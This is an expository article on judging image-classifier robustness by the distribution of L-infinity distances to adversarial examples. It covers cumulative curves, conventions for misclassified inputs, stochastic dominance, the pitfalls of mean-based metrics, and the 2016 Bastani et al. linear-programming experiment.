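# The distribution of L-infinity distances to adversarial examples as a measure of neural network robustness

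## Adversarial distance and the cumulative curve

An image classifier takes an image, represented as a list of numbers, and returns one label from a fixed set, such as "cat" or "truck". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable weights that training fits to labelled examples. A network can label nearly every image in a test set correctly and still mislabel a copy of one in which every pixel has changed by an amount too small to see. The adversarial distance of an image is the size of the smallest change that alters its label. This distance varies from image to image, so to assess a whole network, researchers measure it for many images and plot the share of images at or below each distance. This plot is a cumulative curve, and overlaying two networks' curves is one way to compare their robustness.

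### Adversarial examples and L-infinity distance

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Given an image and a wrong label, they searched for the smallest perturbation (a vector added to the image) that made the network output that label while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. For every image they tried, they found an adversarial example visually indistinguishable from the original. On MNIST, a set of 784-pixel grey images of handwritten digits, a root-mean-square change of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a small network's accuracy from near-perfect to zero. With random noise some sixteen times as large (a standard deviation of 1), about half of the digits were still classified correctly. Adversarial distance therefore depends on the worst direction in which an image can be changed, and a network's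 tolerance of random noise is a poor guide to it.

The size of a perturbation depends on the choice of ruler. The L-infinity distance between two images x and x′ is the largest difference at any single coordinate:

‖x′ − x‖∞ = max over i of |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|

A grey image has one coordinate per pixel and a colour image has three. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) explain in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that limiting this distance to ε means the adversary may not change any individual pixel by more than ε. The adversary may still change any number of pixels, even all 784 at once. Szegedy and colleagues instead used the L2 distance, which is the square root of the summed squared differences.

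Image files usually store each colour channel as an 8-bit integer from 0 to 255, and many networks receive those integers divided by 255, so papers state the threshold ε on either scale. A threshold of 20 levels on the first scale is 20/255, or about 0.078, on the second. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) lists the usual L-infinity thresholds: 0.1 and 0.3 for MNIST, and 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 (about 0.031) for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The MNIST thresholds are much larger, at 25.5 and 76.5 levels.

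### The distance of a single input

Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, defined the distance in two steps. A classifier f is (x, ε)-robust if f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within L-infinity distance ε of x. The adversarial distance, which they call pointwise robustness, is then

ρ(x) = inf { ε ≥ 0 : f is not (x, ε)-robust }

The infimum is the largest number that no member of the set falls below. The definition uses the infimum because the set may have no smallest member. For example, a point exactly on the border between two labels may still have the old label, while every point just beyond it has the new one. If no input receives a different label, the distance is infinite.

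The distance to the nearest adversarial example goes by several names. *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* (Bosman, Berger and colleagues, 2025) uses the "critical ε", the largest perturbation size at which the label provably stays correct. The minimum adversarial distortion is the smallest size at which an error exists. In theory the two differ by a negligible amount, but Bosman and colleagues search a grid of values, so if they prove an image safe at 0.003 and find an adversarial example at 0.005, they record 0.003. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) describes pointwise robustness as an upper bound. The number an attack returns is an upper bound, since a better attack might find a closer example, but pointwise robustness is defined as the exact value.

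### A case that can be worked by hand

A linear classifier with two labels computes a score w·x + b and picks the label by its sign. Suppose that every coordinate of x may move by at most ε. Moving coordinate i changes the score by at most ε|wᵢ|, so the whole perturbation changes it by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. An adversary achieves exactly this much by moving each coordinate the full ε in the direction that pushes the score towards zero. The label can flip only once that change is as large as the score, which gives

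ρ(x) = |w·x + b| / Σ|wᵢ|

*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) gives this formula and its counterparts for other norms. The earlier *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane* (Mangasarian, 1997) uses a closed form for projecting a point onto a plane under any norm as the basis of a method for separating two sets of points.

For w = (3, −1), b = 0 and x = (0.6, 0.2), the score is 1.8 − 0.2 = 1.6 and the absolute weights sum to 4, so the L-infinity distance to the border is 1.6/4 = 0.4. The adversary lowers the first coordinate by 0.4 and raises the second by 0.4, reaching (0.2, 0.6), where the score is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. Under L2 distance, the nearest border point is (0.12, 0.36), at a distance of 1.6/√10, or about 0.51. Its L-infinity distance from x is 0.48, the change in the first coordinate, so under L-infinity it is farther from x than (0.2, 0.6) is.

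The L-infinity distance never exceeds the L2 distance, because the set of points within L-infinity distance ε contains the set within L2 distance ε. Göpfert and colleagues point out that a classifier's L-infinity curve therefore lies at or above its L2 curve everywhere. For a linear classifier, the two curves have the same shape, and changing the norm only stretches the ε axis. For a classifier with curved decision boundaries, the two curves may differ in shape.

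The formula does not account for the limits on pixel values. From x = (0.9, 0.9) it gives 1.8/4 = 0.45, but the matching perturbation would raise the second coordinate to 1.35. If both coordinates must stay between 0 and 1, the second can rise only to 1, so the first must fall to 1/3, and the distance grows to about 0.57.

A linear classifier shows why small changes suffice in large images. If it has 784 weights of absolute size 1 and gives an image a score of 20, each pixel needs to change by only 20/784, about 0.026 or six and a half grey levels, to bring the score to zero. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) points out that linear classifiers have adversarial examples too, though many readers took them for a flaw of deep networks in particular. The distances are harder to measure for deep networks because their decision borders bend and no single formula covers them,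 so published curves mostly rest on bounds instead of exact values.

### From distances to a curve

Let inputs come from some distribution, such as the one that produced the test images. The cumulative distance curve is the distribution function of the adversarial distance:

F(ε) = Pr[ρ(x) ≤ ε]

Bastani and colleagues call F(ε) the adversarial frequency at ε. They estimate it as the fraction of test inputs whose distance is at most ε. The curve never falls as ε grows, and a lower curve means a more robust network, because fewer inputs have an adversarial example within distance ε.

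Here are ten invented distances, one per image, on the 0–1 scale:

0.004, 0.009, 0.013, 0.018, 0.022, 0.027, 0.035, 0.041, 0.058, 0.090

The curve starts at 0, steps up by 0.1 at each of these values and reaches 1 at 0.090. At ε = 4/255, about 0.016, three images have distances at or below the threshold, so the height is 0.3. The height is 0.6 at 8/255 and 0.9 at 20/255.

Robust accuracy at ε is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly under every perturbation of size at most ε. If the network classifies all ten unperturbed images correctly, robust accuracy is one minus the curve's height, which is 0.7 at 4/255, 0.4 at 8/255 and 0.1 at 20/255. A paper that reports only "40% robust accuracy at 8/255" gives one point on this curve.

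Carlini and colleagues mention the average or median minimum distance as a common definition of robustness, and both can be found from the curve. The median is the value of ε at which the curve passes one half, here between 0.022 and 0.027. The mean, here 0.032, equals the area between the curve and the horizontal line at height 1.

### Inputs that the network already gets wrong

Real networks misclassify some unperturbed images, and these misclassified images have no obvious adversarial distance. Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether the original input must be correctly classified. Three conventions are in use.

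Some papers measure the distance at which the network's predicted label changes, whether or not that label was correct. Bastani and colleagues, for example, compare f(x′) with f(x) and do not use the true label. Göpfert and colleagues call the resulting plot a "margin curve", which starts at 0 and includes every input.

Other papers define the distance as the size of the smallest perturbation under which the network's label is wrong, so an image that is already misclassified has distance zero. Göpfert and colleagues reserve the name "robustness curve" for the cumulative curve of these distances, which Risse and colleagues also use. The curve includes every input and starts at the clean error, the share of unperturbed inputs that the network gets wrong.

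Bosman and colleagues leave out misclassified images, so their curves start at 0. The denominator is then the number of correctly classified images, and the set of images can vary from one network to the next.

Now suppose the network mislabels two of the ten images, whose distances, measured relative to their predicted labels, are 0.009 and 0.041. The table gives the height of the curve under each convention, and its last row gives robust accuracy.

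| Treatment of the two misclassified images | Images counted | ε = 0 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 20/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the predicted label | 10 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Distance set to zero | 10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Left out | 8 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.875 |
| Robust accuracy | 10 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

Robust accuracy equals one minus the curve at every threshold only when misclassified inputs have distance zero. If the evaluator has dropped those inputs, one minus the curve must be multiplied by clean accuracy, the share of unperturbed inputs that the network classifies correctly. At 8/255, this gives a robust accuracy of 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.30. An input whose distance is exactly ε may still be safe at ε if the distance is an infimum that no adversarial example attains. Risse and colleagues avoid this problem by counting the inputs for which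 an error exists within ε.

No such conversion exists when distances are measured from the predicted label, because the curve does not show which images were misclassified. This curve can lie below the zero-distance curve by at most the clean error. Bastani and colleagues studied an MNIST network with 99.08% clean accuracy, for which the gap is at most 0.92 percentage points, and a CIFAR-10 network with 91.31%, for which it is at most 8.69.

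A classifier that labels every image "cat" shows the difference. On a test set with ten equally common classes, no perturbation ever changes its label, so its predicted-label curve is flat at 0, a perfect result. Leaving out the misclassified images gives the same flat line, based only on the one tenth of images that show cats. Only the zero-distance convention reveals the failure, with a curve that starts at 0.9 and stays there. The predicted-label version is still useful because it requires no true labels and describes how far inputs lie from the network's decision boundaries, whether or not the network is right.

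The choice of convention matters most in comparisons that involve adversarial training. The trainer repeatedly searches for perturbations, usually up to one fixed ε, that make the current network err, and adjusts the weights so that the network labels the perturbed inputs correctly. Szegedy and colleagues mixed adversarial examples into the training of a small network, but the search took too much computation at the time for the method to be practical, according to *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*.

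Networks trained for robustness often lose clean accuracy. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu et al., 2019) reports a clean accuracy of 78.0% for an ordinarily trained network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and 49.0% for one trained for robustness. If misclassified images are assigned distance zero, the robust network's curve starts at 0.51 and the ordinary network's at 0.22, so the robust network starts out worse and can overtake the ordinary one only at larger ε. If the evaluator leaves misclassified images out, both curves start at 0 and no longer show the difference in clean accuracy. The robust network is then also tested on only the 49% of images that it classifies correctly, which may well be the easier ones.

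### Plots that run the other way

Many papers instead plot the share of inputs whose distance is greater than ε. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) call this the "robustness–perturbation curve" in *Adversarial Frontiers*. It starts at clean accuracy and falls towards zero, and a higher curve is better. For the ten images above, it would pass through 0.80, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, as shown in the last row of the table.

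The area under such a falling curve gives a single score, but that score depends on where the curve starts. According to *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), it therefore does not fairly compare models that differ in clean accuracy.

Dong and colleagues plot the network's accuracy under attack, which falls as ε grows, and the attack's success rate, which rises. The two do not add up to one, because accuracy is a fraction of all test images, while the success rate of an untargeted attack (one that accepts any wrong label) is a fraction of only the correctly classified ones. In the example at 8/255, a perfect attack would reduce accuracy to 0.30 and have a success rate of 0.625.

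"Robustness curve" means a rising curve in the work of Göpfert and colleagues and a falling one elsewhere, so a plot's left end is a safer guide to reading it than its name. A curve that starts at zero or at the clean error and rises is cumulative, and lower is better. A curve that starts at clean accuracy and falls shows the fraction of inputs still classified correctly at each distance, and higher is better.

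## Theory: when one curve shows a more robust network

A lower cumulative curve means a more robust network, but two curves may cross as ε grows. Robust accuracy, the quantiles and the mean distance all rank the networks the same way if one curve never rises above the other. If the curves cross, these measures can disagree, and the ranking depends on which perturbation sizes matter.

### Dominance

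Let F be the cumulative distance curve of network A and G that of network B, on the same population of inputs. A dominates B if

F(ε) ≤ G(ε) for every ε ≥ 0, and F(ε) < G(ε) for at least one ε

Statisticians call this relation first-order stochastic dominance. We can check it on a test set by sorting each network's distances from smallest to largest. A dominates B if every entry in A's list is at least as large as the entry at the same place in B's, and at least one is larger.

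Suppose network A's curve is never above network B's and is below it at some thresholds. If misclassified inputs have distance zero, robust accuracy at each threshold is one minus the curve's height, so A's is never lower than B's and is higher at some thresholds. The p-quantile of the distances is the smallest ε at which the curve reaches height p, so each of A's quantiles is at least as large as B's. A's mean distance, if finite, is also larger, because the mean equals the area above the curve.

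B also cannot score higher on any measure that gives each input a value that never falls as its distance grows and then averages those values. Robust accuracy at a threshold ε is one such measure, with a value of 1 for inputs whose distance exceeds ε and 0 for the rest. So if two curves differ and neither network dominates, each network has the higher robust accuracy at some threshold.

The conclusion about robust accuracy fails under the other two treatments of misclassified inputs. If distance is measured to the nearest input where the predicted label changes, a classifier that labels every image "cat" has a curve that stays at zero, so it dominates any network whose curve ever rises. Excluding misclassified inputs can also mislead. Suppose A classifies 50% of images correctly and an adversary can flip 20% of those at some ε, while B classifies 80% correctly and the adversary can flip 30%.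 A has the lower curve at that ε, but its robust accuracy is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, compared with 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 for B.

Dominance is also defined by exact distances, but attacks give only upper bounds on them. A's curve may therefore look lower only because the attack worked less well on A. Bounds can still establish that A dominates B if the curve of proven lower bounds on A's distances lies below the curve of distances to adversarial examples found for B.

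A dominant network can still be less robust on a particular input. Suppose three images have distances of 10, 4 and 7 (in 255ths) under A and 3, 9 and 6 under B. The sorted lists are 4, 7, 10 and 3, 6, 9, so A dominates. Yet a perturbation of size 5 can fool A on the second image but not B. The curve does not show which image has which distance, so finding such cases requires comparing the networks image by image. However, if every image has a larger distance under A, then A must dominate.

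### Curves that cross

Suppose that half of A's inputs have distance 2 and half have distance 20, while all of B's have distance 8, again in 255ths. A's curve rises to one half at 2 and stays there until 20. B's curve jumps from 0 to 1 at 8. B's curve is lower from 2 up to 8, and A's is lower from 8 up to 20.

| Measure | A | B | More robust network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy at ε = 4 | 0.5 | 1 | B |
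| Robust accuracy at ε = 10 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Mean distance | 11 | 8 | A |
| 5% quantile | 2 | 8 | B |
| 95% quantile | 20 | 8 | A |

If an adversary can change each pixel by at most 4 levels, B never errs and A errs on half its inputs. If the limit is 10 levels, B always errs and A still errs on half. The curves don't show which limit to use for the comparison. A's median is also ambiguous, because any value from 2 to 20 splits its inputs in half. The quantile definition above gives 2, which ranks B as more robust, while averaging the two middle values gives 11, which ranks A as more robust.

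Risse and colleagues give a similar example, in which a smooth border and a wavy one both separate two classes perfectly. At one threshold ε, the robust error (the share of inputs with an error within distance ε) is 0 for the wavy border and 0.5 for the smooth one. When ε doubles, the wavy border's robust error rises to 1, while the smooth one's stays at 0.5.

A crossing can be summarised by the share of the ε range over which each curve is lower. *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (2026) defines an index of this type for curves fitted to performance under random noise. The index is 1 if a network's curve lies entirely below another's, 0 if it lies entirely above, and a fraction if they cross. By the same method, A scores better than B on the range from 0 to 20, since A's curve is lower over 12 levels and B's over 6. But this comparison gives a perturbation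 of 19 levels the same weight as one of 3, and it ignores how far apart the curves are.

### Reversals at any chosen thresholds

Risse and colleagues prove that the order of two classifiers by robust error can reverse at any chosen thresholds. For any two finite sets of positive thresholds, T₁ and T₂, with no member in common, there is a distribution of labelled inputs and a pair of classifiers such that one classifier has the lower robust error at every threshold in T₁ and the other does at every threshold in T₂.

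The proof uses single numbers as inputs, like images of one grey pixel. Each classifier labels a pixel "light" if it is at or above a cut-off and "dark" if it is below. The two classifiers' cut-offs are far apart, but all the dark inputs lie below both and all the light inputs lie above both, so both classifiers are perfectly accurate. The lower cut-off is near the dark inputs and far from the light ones, so for that classifier only dark inputs can have adversarial examples within the thresholds considered. For the classifier with the higher cut-off, only light inputs can. We can therefore shape the first classifier's curve by placing the dark inputs and the second's by placing the light inputs.

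For T₁ = {2, 8} and T₂ = {4, 16}, the construction can put the cut-offs at grey levels 112 and 144. Out of every nine inputs, five are dark and four are light. One dark input is at level 111, two are at 106 and two are at 94, which puts them 1, 6 and 18 levels below the cut-off at 112. Two light inputs are at 147 and two are at 156, which puts them 3 and 12 levels above the cut-off at 144. Every input is more than 30 levels from the other cut-off.

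| ε | Robust error, cut-off at 112 | Robust error, cut-off at 144 | More robust cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/9 | 0 | 144 |
| 4 | 1/9 | 2/9 | 112 |
| 8 | 3/9 | 2/9 | 144 |
| 16 | 3/9 | 4/9 | 112 |

The lone input at level 111 first puts one curve 1/9 above the other. The curves then rise alternately by 2/9, and each rise moves the lower curve above the other. The rises at 3, 6 and 12 are midway between neighbouring thresholds. Longer lists of thresholds only require more steps, and if the two sets do not alternate, one can add thresholds until they do. The printed proof reverses the two classifiers relative to the theorem, but swapping their names fixes this.

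In their main text, Risse and colleagues state the result for "any two disjoint sets", without the word "finite", which makes it too strong. A distribution function is continuous from the right, so a curve that is strictly lower than another at some ε stays lower at slightly larger thresholds. Two curves therefore cannot have one order at all rational thresholds and the opposite order at all irrational ones.

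The theorem uses constructed data to show that crossings are possible. It does not estimate how often they occur between trained networks, though Risse and colleagues also measured several crossings on CIFAR-10. The theorem implies that results at one threshold, or at any finite list of thresholds, cannot by themselves establish dominance. Risse and colleagues reviewed 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three machine learning conferences in 2019 and 2020, and 12 of them gave results for only one threshold.

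### Changing the norm

L-infinity and L2 belong to a family of distances. For a finite p of at least 1, the Lp norm of a vector is the p-th root of the sum of its absolute entries raised to the power p, and L-infinity is the limit as p grows. For a linear classifier with weights w, a perturbation of Lp size ε can change the score w·x + b by at most ε‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. This bound is Hölder's inequality, and some perturbation always reaches it. The Lp distance from x to the border is therefore

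|w·x + b| / ‖w‖_q

For L-infinity, q is 1, which gives the earlier formula. For L2, q is 2, and for L1 the denominator is the largest absolute weight.

A change of norm thus multiplies all of a linear classifier's distances by the same constant. If F∞ and F₂ are its L-infinity and L2 curves, then

F∞(ε) = F₂(cε), with c = ‖w‖₁ / ‖w‖₂

For w = (3, −1), c is 4/√10, or about 1.26, so the L-infinity curve at ε is as high as the L2 curve at 1.26ε. Misclassified inputs have distance zero in every norm, so they raise both curves equally. Göpfert and colleagues showed this for L1, L2 and L-infinity, and Risse and colleagues extended it to every p from 1 to infinity.

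But the constant depends on the weights, so changing the norm can stretch two linear classifiers' curves by different amounts, and a crossing may appear or vanish. Risse and colleagues illustrate this with two linear classifiers whose curves cross in L2 but not in L-infinity. Two inputs are enough to reproduce the effect. Suppose classifier U labels a point by the sign of x₁ and classifier V by the sign of x₁ + x₂. Both correctly label the inputs (3, 1), which is positive, and (−10, −6), which is negative.

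| Input | U, L-infinity | V, L-infinity | U, L2 | V, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2.83 |
| (−10, −6) | 10 | 8 | 10 | 11.31 |

In L-infinity, U's robust accuracy is at least as high as V's at every threshold. In L2, U's distances stay the same while V's grow by a factor of √2, so the curves cross. At an L2 threshold of 11, V's robust accuracy is one half and U's is zero.

Göpfert and colleagues also plotted curves for linear classifiers from earlier papers. In an example from Tsipras and colleagues, the label y is +1 or −1. One coordinate of the input equals y with probability p and −y otherwise, and many other coordinates are weakly related to the label, each with mean ηy and standard deviation 1. A classifier that averages the weak coordinates is more accurate but less robust than one that uses only the strong coordinate. With p = 0.95, η = 0.02 and 10,000 weak coordinates,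 the averaging classifier's L-infinity curve rises from about 2% at ε = 0 to about 98% at ε = 0.04. The other classifier's curve stays at 5% until ε = 1, so the two cross at a very small ε. The classifier that uses one coordinate has the same curve in L1, L2 and L-infinity, because its weight vector has a single non-zero entry of 1 and therefore has length 1 in all three norms.

When the border between classes is curved, changing the norm can change the shape of the robustness curve. Göpfert and colleagues take the parabola x₂ = x₁² as a border and place points at L2 distance 1 from it. Two such points are (0, −1), directly below the vertex, and (1.21, −0.46), which lies diagonally from the nearest point of the parabola. Their L-infinity distances are 1 and 0.71, and their L1 distances are 1 and 1.41. If the two points are equally likely, the L2 curve rises from 0 to 1 in one step, while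 the L-infinity and L1 curves each rise in two. In d dimensions, the L2 distance can exceed the L-infinity distance by a factor of up to √d, which is about 55 for the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image. One can therefore infer little about a network's L2 curve from its L-infinity curve.

### The mean distance as an area

A distance ρ equals the length of the interval of thresholds below it, so one can write it as an integral of a function that is 1 while ε < ρ and 0 afterwards. Averaging over inputs turns that function into the probability that ρ exceeds ε:

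mean of ρ = ∫₀^∞ Pr[ρ > ε] dε = ∫₀^∞ (1 − F(ε)) dε

The integral on the right is the area between the cumulative curve and the horizontal line at height 1. For network A above, the gap to that line is 1 from 0 to 2 and one half from 2 to 20, so the area is 2 + 9 = 11. For B, the gap is 1 from 0 to 8, so the area is 8. If one network dominates another, its curve is lower over at least a short interval, so its area is strictly larger, provided both areas are finite.

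A plot that stops at some ε_max shows only part of this area. That part equals the mean distance when any distance above ε_max is counted as ε_max. Carlini and colleagues advise extending the axis until the attack succeeds on every input, so that the plot shows the whole area. *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) proposes the area under the accuracy curve as a score so that evaluations cover a wide range of perturbation sizes, but the score still requires a choice of ε_max. Whether A or B scores higher depends on that choice. With ε_max at 10, the area is 6 for A and 8 for B. The areas are equal at 14, and A's is larger for any ε_max beyond that.

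*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* (2023) criticizes another area score for using all of the accuracy curve above random guessing, regardless of which perturbations the planned application will face. The objection applies to any area with fixed limits, including the Defense Optimality Index of Scionis and colleagues, which divides a network's area by that of the best results in a pool. Such scores don't require choosing a single ε, but they weight every ε in the range equally.

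Even when two curves cross, one network's area can be at least as large as the other's at every ε_max. If the farther half of A's inputs were at 12 instead of 20, for example, this would be true of B, and the full areas would be 8 for B and 7 for A. A would still have the higher robust accuracy at ε = 10. Statisticians call this weaker relation between the areas second-order stochastic dominance. When it holds, everyone who values each additional level of distance no more than the one before ranks the two networks the same way.

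### Mean against quantile

The mean has been used as a summary since at least 2015, when *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* defined a classifier's robustness as its average L2 distance to adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues call the mean or median distance the most useful single number for attacks that don't limit the size of the perturbation. In *MACER*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020) chose the mean because curves can cross, and two models are hard to compare unless one is better at every radius. Their distances are certified L2 radii, the perturbation sizes up to which a proof guarantees that the predicted label stays the same. In one CIFAR-10 comparison, their network had higher certified accuracy than an adversarially trained one at radius 0.50 (59% against 57%) but lower at 0.75 (43% against 47%). Its mean radius was higher, at 0.556 against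 0.538.

A few very large distances can raise the mean even if the distances for most inputs don't increase. The classifier that ignores its input and labels everything "cat" is an extreme case. Its distance is infinite on the one tenth of images that show cats and zero on the others. Even if the evaluator caps the infinite distances at 255, the largest possible pixel change, the mean is 25.5, more than twice A's mean and three times B's.

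Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, prove a version of this for randomized smoothing, a method that classifies an image by a vote over many noisy copies. A classifier that always gives the same answer can reach an arbitrarily high mean certified radius if the certification uses enough copies. They also trained a network while deliberately neglecting hard inputs. It had the highest mean in their CIFAR-10 comparison at a medium noise level, 0.760 against 0.562 for plain training with noise. But its accuracy on unperturbed images was lower, 59.3% against 68.7%, and its certified accuracy was higher only at larger radii. They found seven papers that claimed the best results to date based on the mean alone, without an improvement at every radius.

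Part of this problem is specific to randomized smoothing, where the certified radius rises steeply as the vote becomes nearly unanimous. The rest also applies to L-infinity distances, because a gain of 10 levels on an input that is already safe raises the mean as much as the same gain on a fragile input. Sun and colleagues recommend comparing whole distributions and calling one model consistently better only when it leads at every level, which is a dominance test.

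A low quantile describes the fragile inputs instead. B's 5% quantile of 8 means that fewer than 5% of its inputs have a distance below 8. But a quantile reflects only one point of the curve. If a network misclassifies 4% of its inputs and has distance 9 on all the others, its 5% quantile is 9, higher than B's, although B makes no errors on unperturbed inputs. Its mean, 8.64, is also higher than B's, and only the left end of the curve shows its errors.

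### Adversarial severity

Bastani and colleagues paired the height of the curve at ε, their adversarial frequency, with a statistic they call adversarial severity:

μ(ε) = mean of ρ(x) over the inputs with ρ(x) ≤ ε

A smaller value means worse adversarial severity, because the adversarial examples lie closer to the original inputs. "Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints" leaves out inputs with distances larger than ε on the ground that once an input is robust at ε, its degree of robustness does not matter.

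Because adversarial severity averages only the distances within ε, it can get worse when a network becomes more robust. Suppose that a network has two inputs, at distances 5 and 15, and that ε is 20. Both inputs count, so the severity is 10. Further training moves the second input to 25 and leaves the first at 5. The new network dominates the old one, and its adversarial frequency has fallen from 1 to one half. But the second input no longer counts towards the average, so the severity has dropped from 10 to 5, which is worse by definition.

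Something similar may have happened in one of the comparisons by Bastani and colleagues. After they trained an MNIST network further on adversarial examples, its frequency at 20 levels fell from 7.15% to 5.03%, and its severity fell from 12.4 to 11.7. These figures would result if the distances of 212 of the 10,000 test images, which had averaged about 14, had all risen above 20 and the other distances had not changed. The published averages are not enough to tell whether this happened.

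Bastani and colleagues treat frequency as usually the more important statistic and use severity to separate networks with similar frequencies. Severity is sound for this purpose because, if two networks have the same frequency at ε and one dominates the other, the dominant network's severity value cannot be lower. Wang and colleagues repeat this advice in their survey. They also give the general rule that a smaller severity value indicates a less robust model, which fails in the two-input example. Confusingly, both papers use "low severity" to describe adversarial examples that are far away, for which μ is large.

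Multiplying the frequency by ε − μ(ε) combines the two statistics into one without the defect. The product is the average shortfall, meaning the average amount by which distances fall below ε, with inputs beyond ε counting as zero. It equals the area under the cumulative curve up to ε, so a dominant network can never have the larger shortfall. In the two-input example, the shortfall drops from 1 × (20 − 10) = 10 to 0.5 × (20 − 5) = 7.5. For the MNIST network, it drops from about 0.54 to 0.42 levels, so the further training helped by this measure.

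*Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (2020) later used the name "adversarial severity" for a different quantity, the mean distance over all inputs, with no threshold. That mean rises from 10 to 15 in the two-input example, so readers have to check which definition a severity figure uses.

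## The 2016 experiment that compared networks by cumulative curves

Bastani and colleagues introduced adversarial frequency and severity to determine whether a network trained on adversarial examples had become more robust or only resisted the algorithm that produced them. In 2016, researchers often found adversarial examples with one algorithm, trained the network on them and then ran the same algorithm again. If it found fewer examples, they concluded that the network was more robust, although a different algorithm might still have found as many as before. Bastani and colleagues devised a new way to estimate adversarial distance and trained copies of a network on adversarial examples from the new method and from an older one. They then plotted each copy's cumulative distance curve using both methods' estimates.

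### A network as a set of linear constraints

The method applies to networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU receives a number u, which is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, and outputs h = max(0, u). An active unit has a positive u and passes it on unchanged. An inactive unit has a negative u and outputs 0. Linear equations describe the weighted sums, and an either/or choice describes each unit:

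either u ≤ 0 and h = 0, or u ≥ 0 and h = u

A few more inequalities require a given label to score at least as high as every other label. Bastani and colleagues show that the network assigns that label to an image exactly when all these constraints can hold at once. The adversarial distance is then the smallest L-infinity distance from the original image to an image that satisfies the constraints for some other label.

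The choices make this problem hard, because n units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations. Bastani and colleagues state in slides from 2018 that exact calculation "did not scale", so they fix every choice in advance. They run the original image through the network, record which units are active, and search only among images that produce the same pattern. The network is a linear function of the pixels for these images, so finding the nearest one with another label is a linear program. Linear programs minimise a linear quantity under linear constraints, and fast solvers exist for them. The quantity here is a single number t, and the constraints −t ≤ x′ᵢ − xᵢ ≤ t prevent any pixel from changing by more than t.

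In a small example, a network has one input pixel x and one ReLU with output h = max(0, x − 0.5). The network computes the score x − 0.1 − 6h and picks label A if the score is positive and label B if it is negative. At x = 0.4 the ReLU is inactive, so h is 0, the score is 0.3 and the label is A. The linear program keeps the ReLU inactive, which limits the search to x ≤ 0.5 and simplifies the score to x − 0.1. This score reaches zero at x = 0.1, so the estimated distance is 0.3.

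The displayed formula for fixing the choices in Bastani and colleagues' paper swaps the two cases, so that an inactive unit passes on its input and an active one outputs 0. In the example, this would make h equal to −0.1 and the score 0.9 instead of 0.3. One of the paper's conference reviewers noticed the swap, but the formula stayed in the paper. The surrounding text and an earlier formula give the correct rule, so the swap is probably a misprint that did not affect the experiments.

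Two shortcuts save time. First, the program looks only for images with the label that the network ranks second for the original image, instead of trying every other label. Second, the solver starts with the equations alone, adds any inequalities that its solution violates, and solves again until the solution satisfies every inequality. That solution is also the best one for the full problem, because adding the remaining constraints can't make a better one possible. On the MNIST network, this reduced the time per image from over two minutes to about 1.5 seconds.

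### Why the estimates can only be too large

The linear program searches only one region and one label, so it can miss a closer adversarial example but never returns a distance smaller than the true one. In the one-pixel example, the unit becomes active above x = 0.5 and the score becomes 2.9 − 5x, which reaches zero at x = 0.58. The true distance is therefore 0.18, not 0.3. If the region contains no image with the second-ranked label, the program has no solution, and the original image counts as robust at every threshold. The estimated cumulative curve therefore lies at or below the true one, which makes the network look at least as robust as it is.

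In *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018) give a condition under which a one-region answer is exact. They compare the distance from the image to the edge of its region with the distance to the nearest decision border, computed as if the region's linear function applied everywhere. If the border is no farther than the edge, the distance to the border is the exact adversarial distance, because every point outside the region is at least as far away. If the edge is nearer, its distance is only a lower bound. In the one-pixel example, the edge is 0.1 away and the border 0.3, so the true distance is at least 0.1.

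Ordinary networks rarely meet this condition. Croce and colleagues tested three plainly trained MNIST networks under L2 distance and could guarantee the exact distance for at most 0.02% of test images, because the regions were small. An answer found by searching one region can still be right without the guarantee. Croce and Hein (2018) also start with the image's own region in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, then search many others. They say the image's own region holds the best adversarial example "in some cases".

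A reviewer of Bastani and colleagues' paper made the related point that a network may be approximately linear over a much larger area than the one where it is exactly linear. Bastani and colleagues had justified restricting the search to the image's own linear region by arguing that linearity causes adversarial examples, but this does not imply that the closest example lies in that region.

### Networks, baseline and training

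Bastani and colleagues used LeNet for MNIST and a 23-layer network-in-network design for CIFAR-10. LeNet is an early convolutional network (one that applies the same small filters across the whole image), and they replaced its original units with ReLUs. They set the threshold at 20 pixel levels out of 255 for both networks.

Their baseline was the method that Szegedy and colleagues had used to find the first adversarial examples. It uses L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation algorithm, to minimise a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and a loss that is low when the network outputs the target label. Bastani and colleagues ran it with the tool from *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (Tabacof and Valle, 2015), which doubles the weight on the loss until L-BFGS finds an adversarial example, then repeatedly halves the interval between a weight that fails and one that succeeds. The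 baseline also targeted the second-ranked label and took about as long per image as the linear program.

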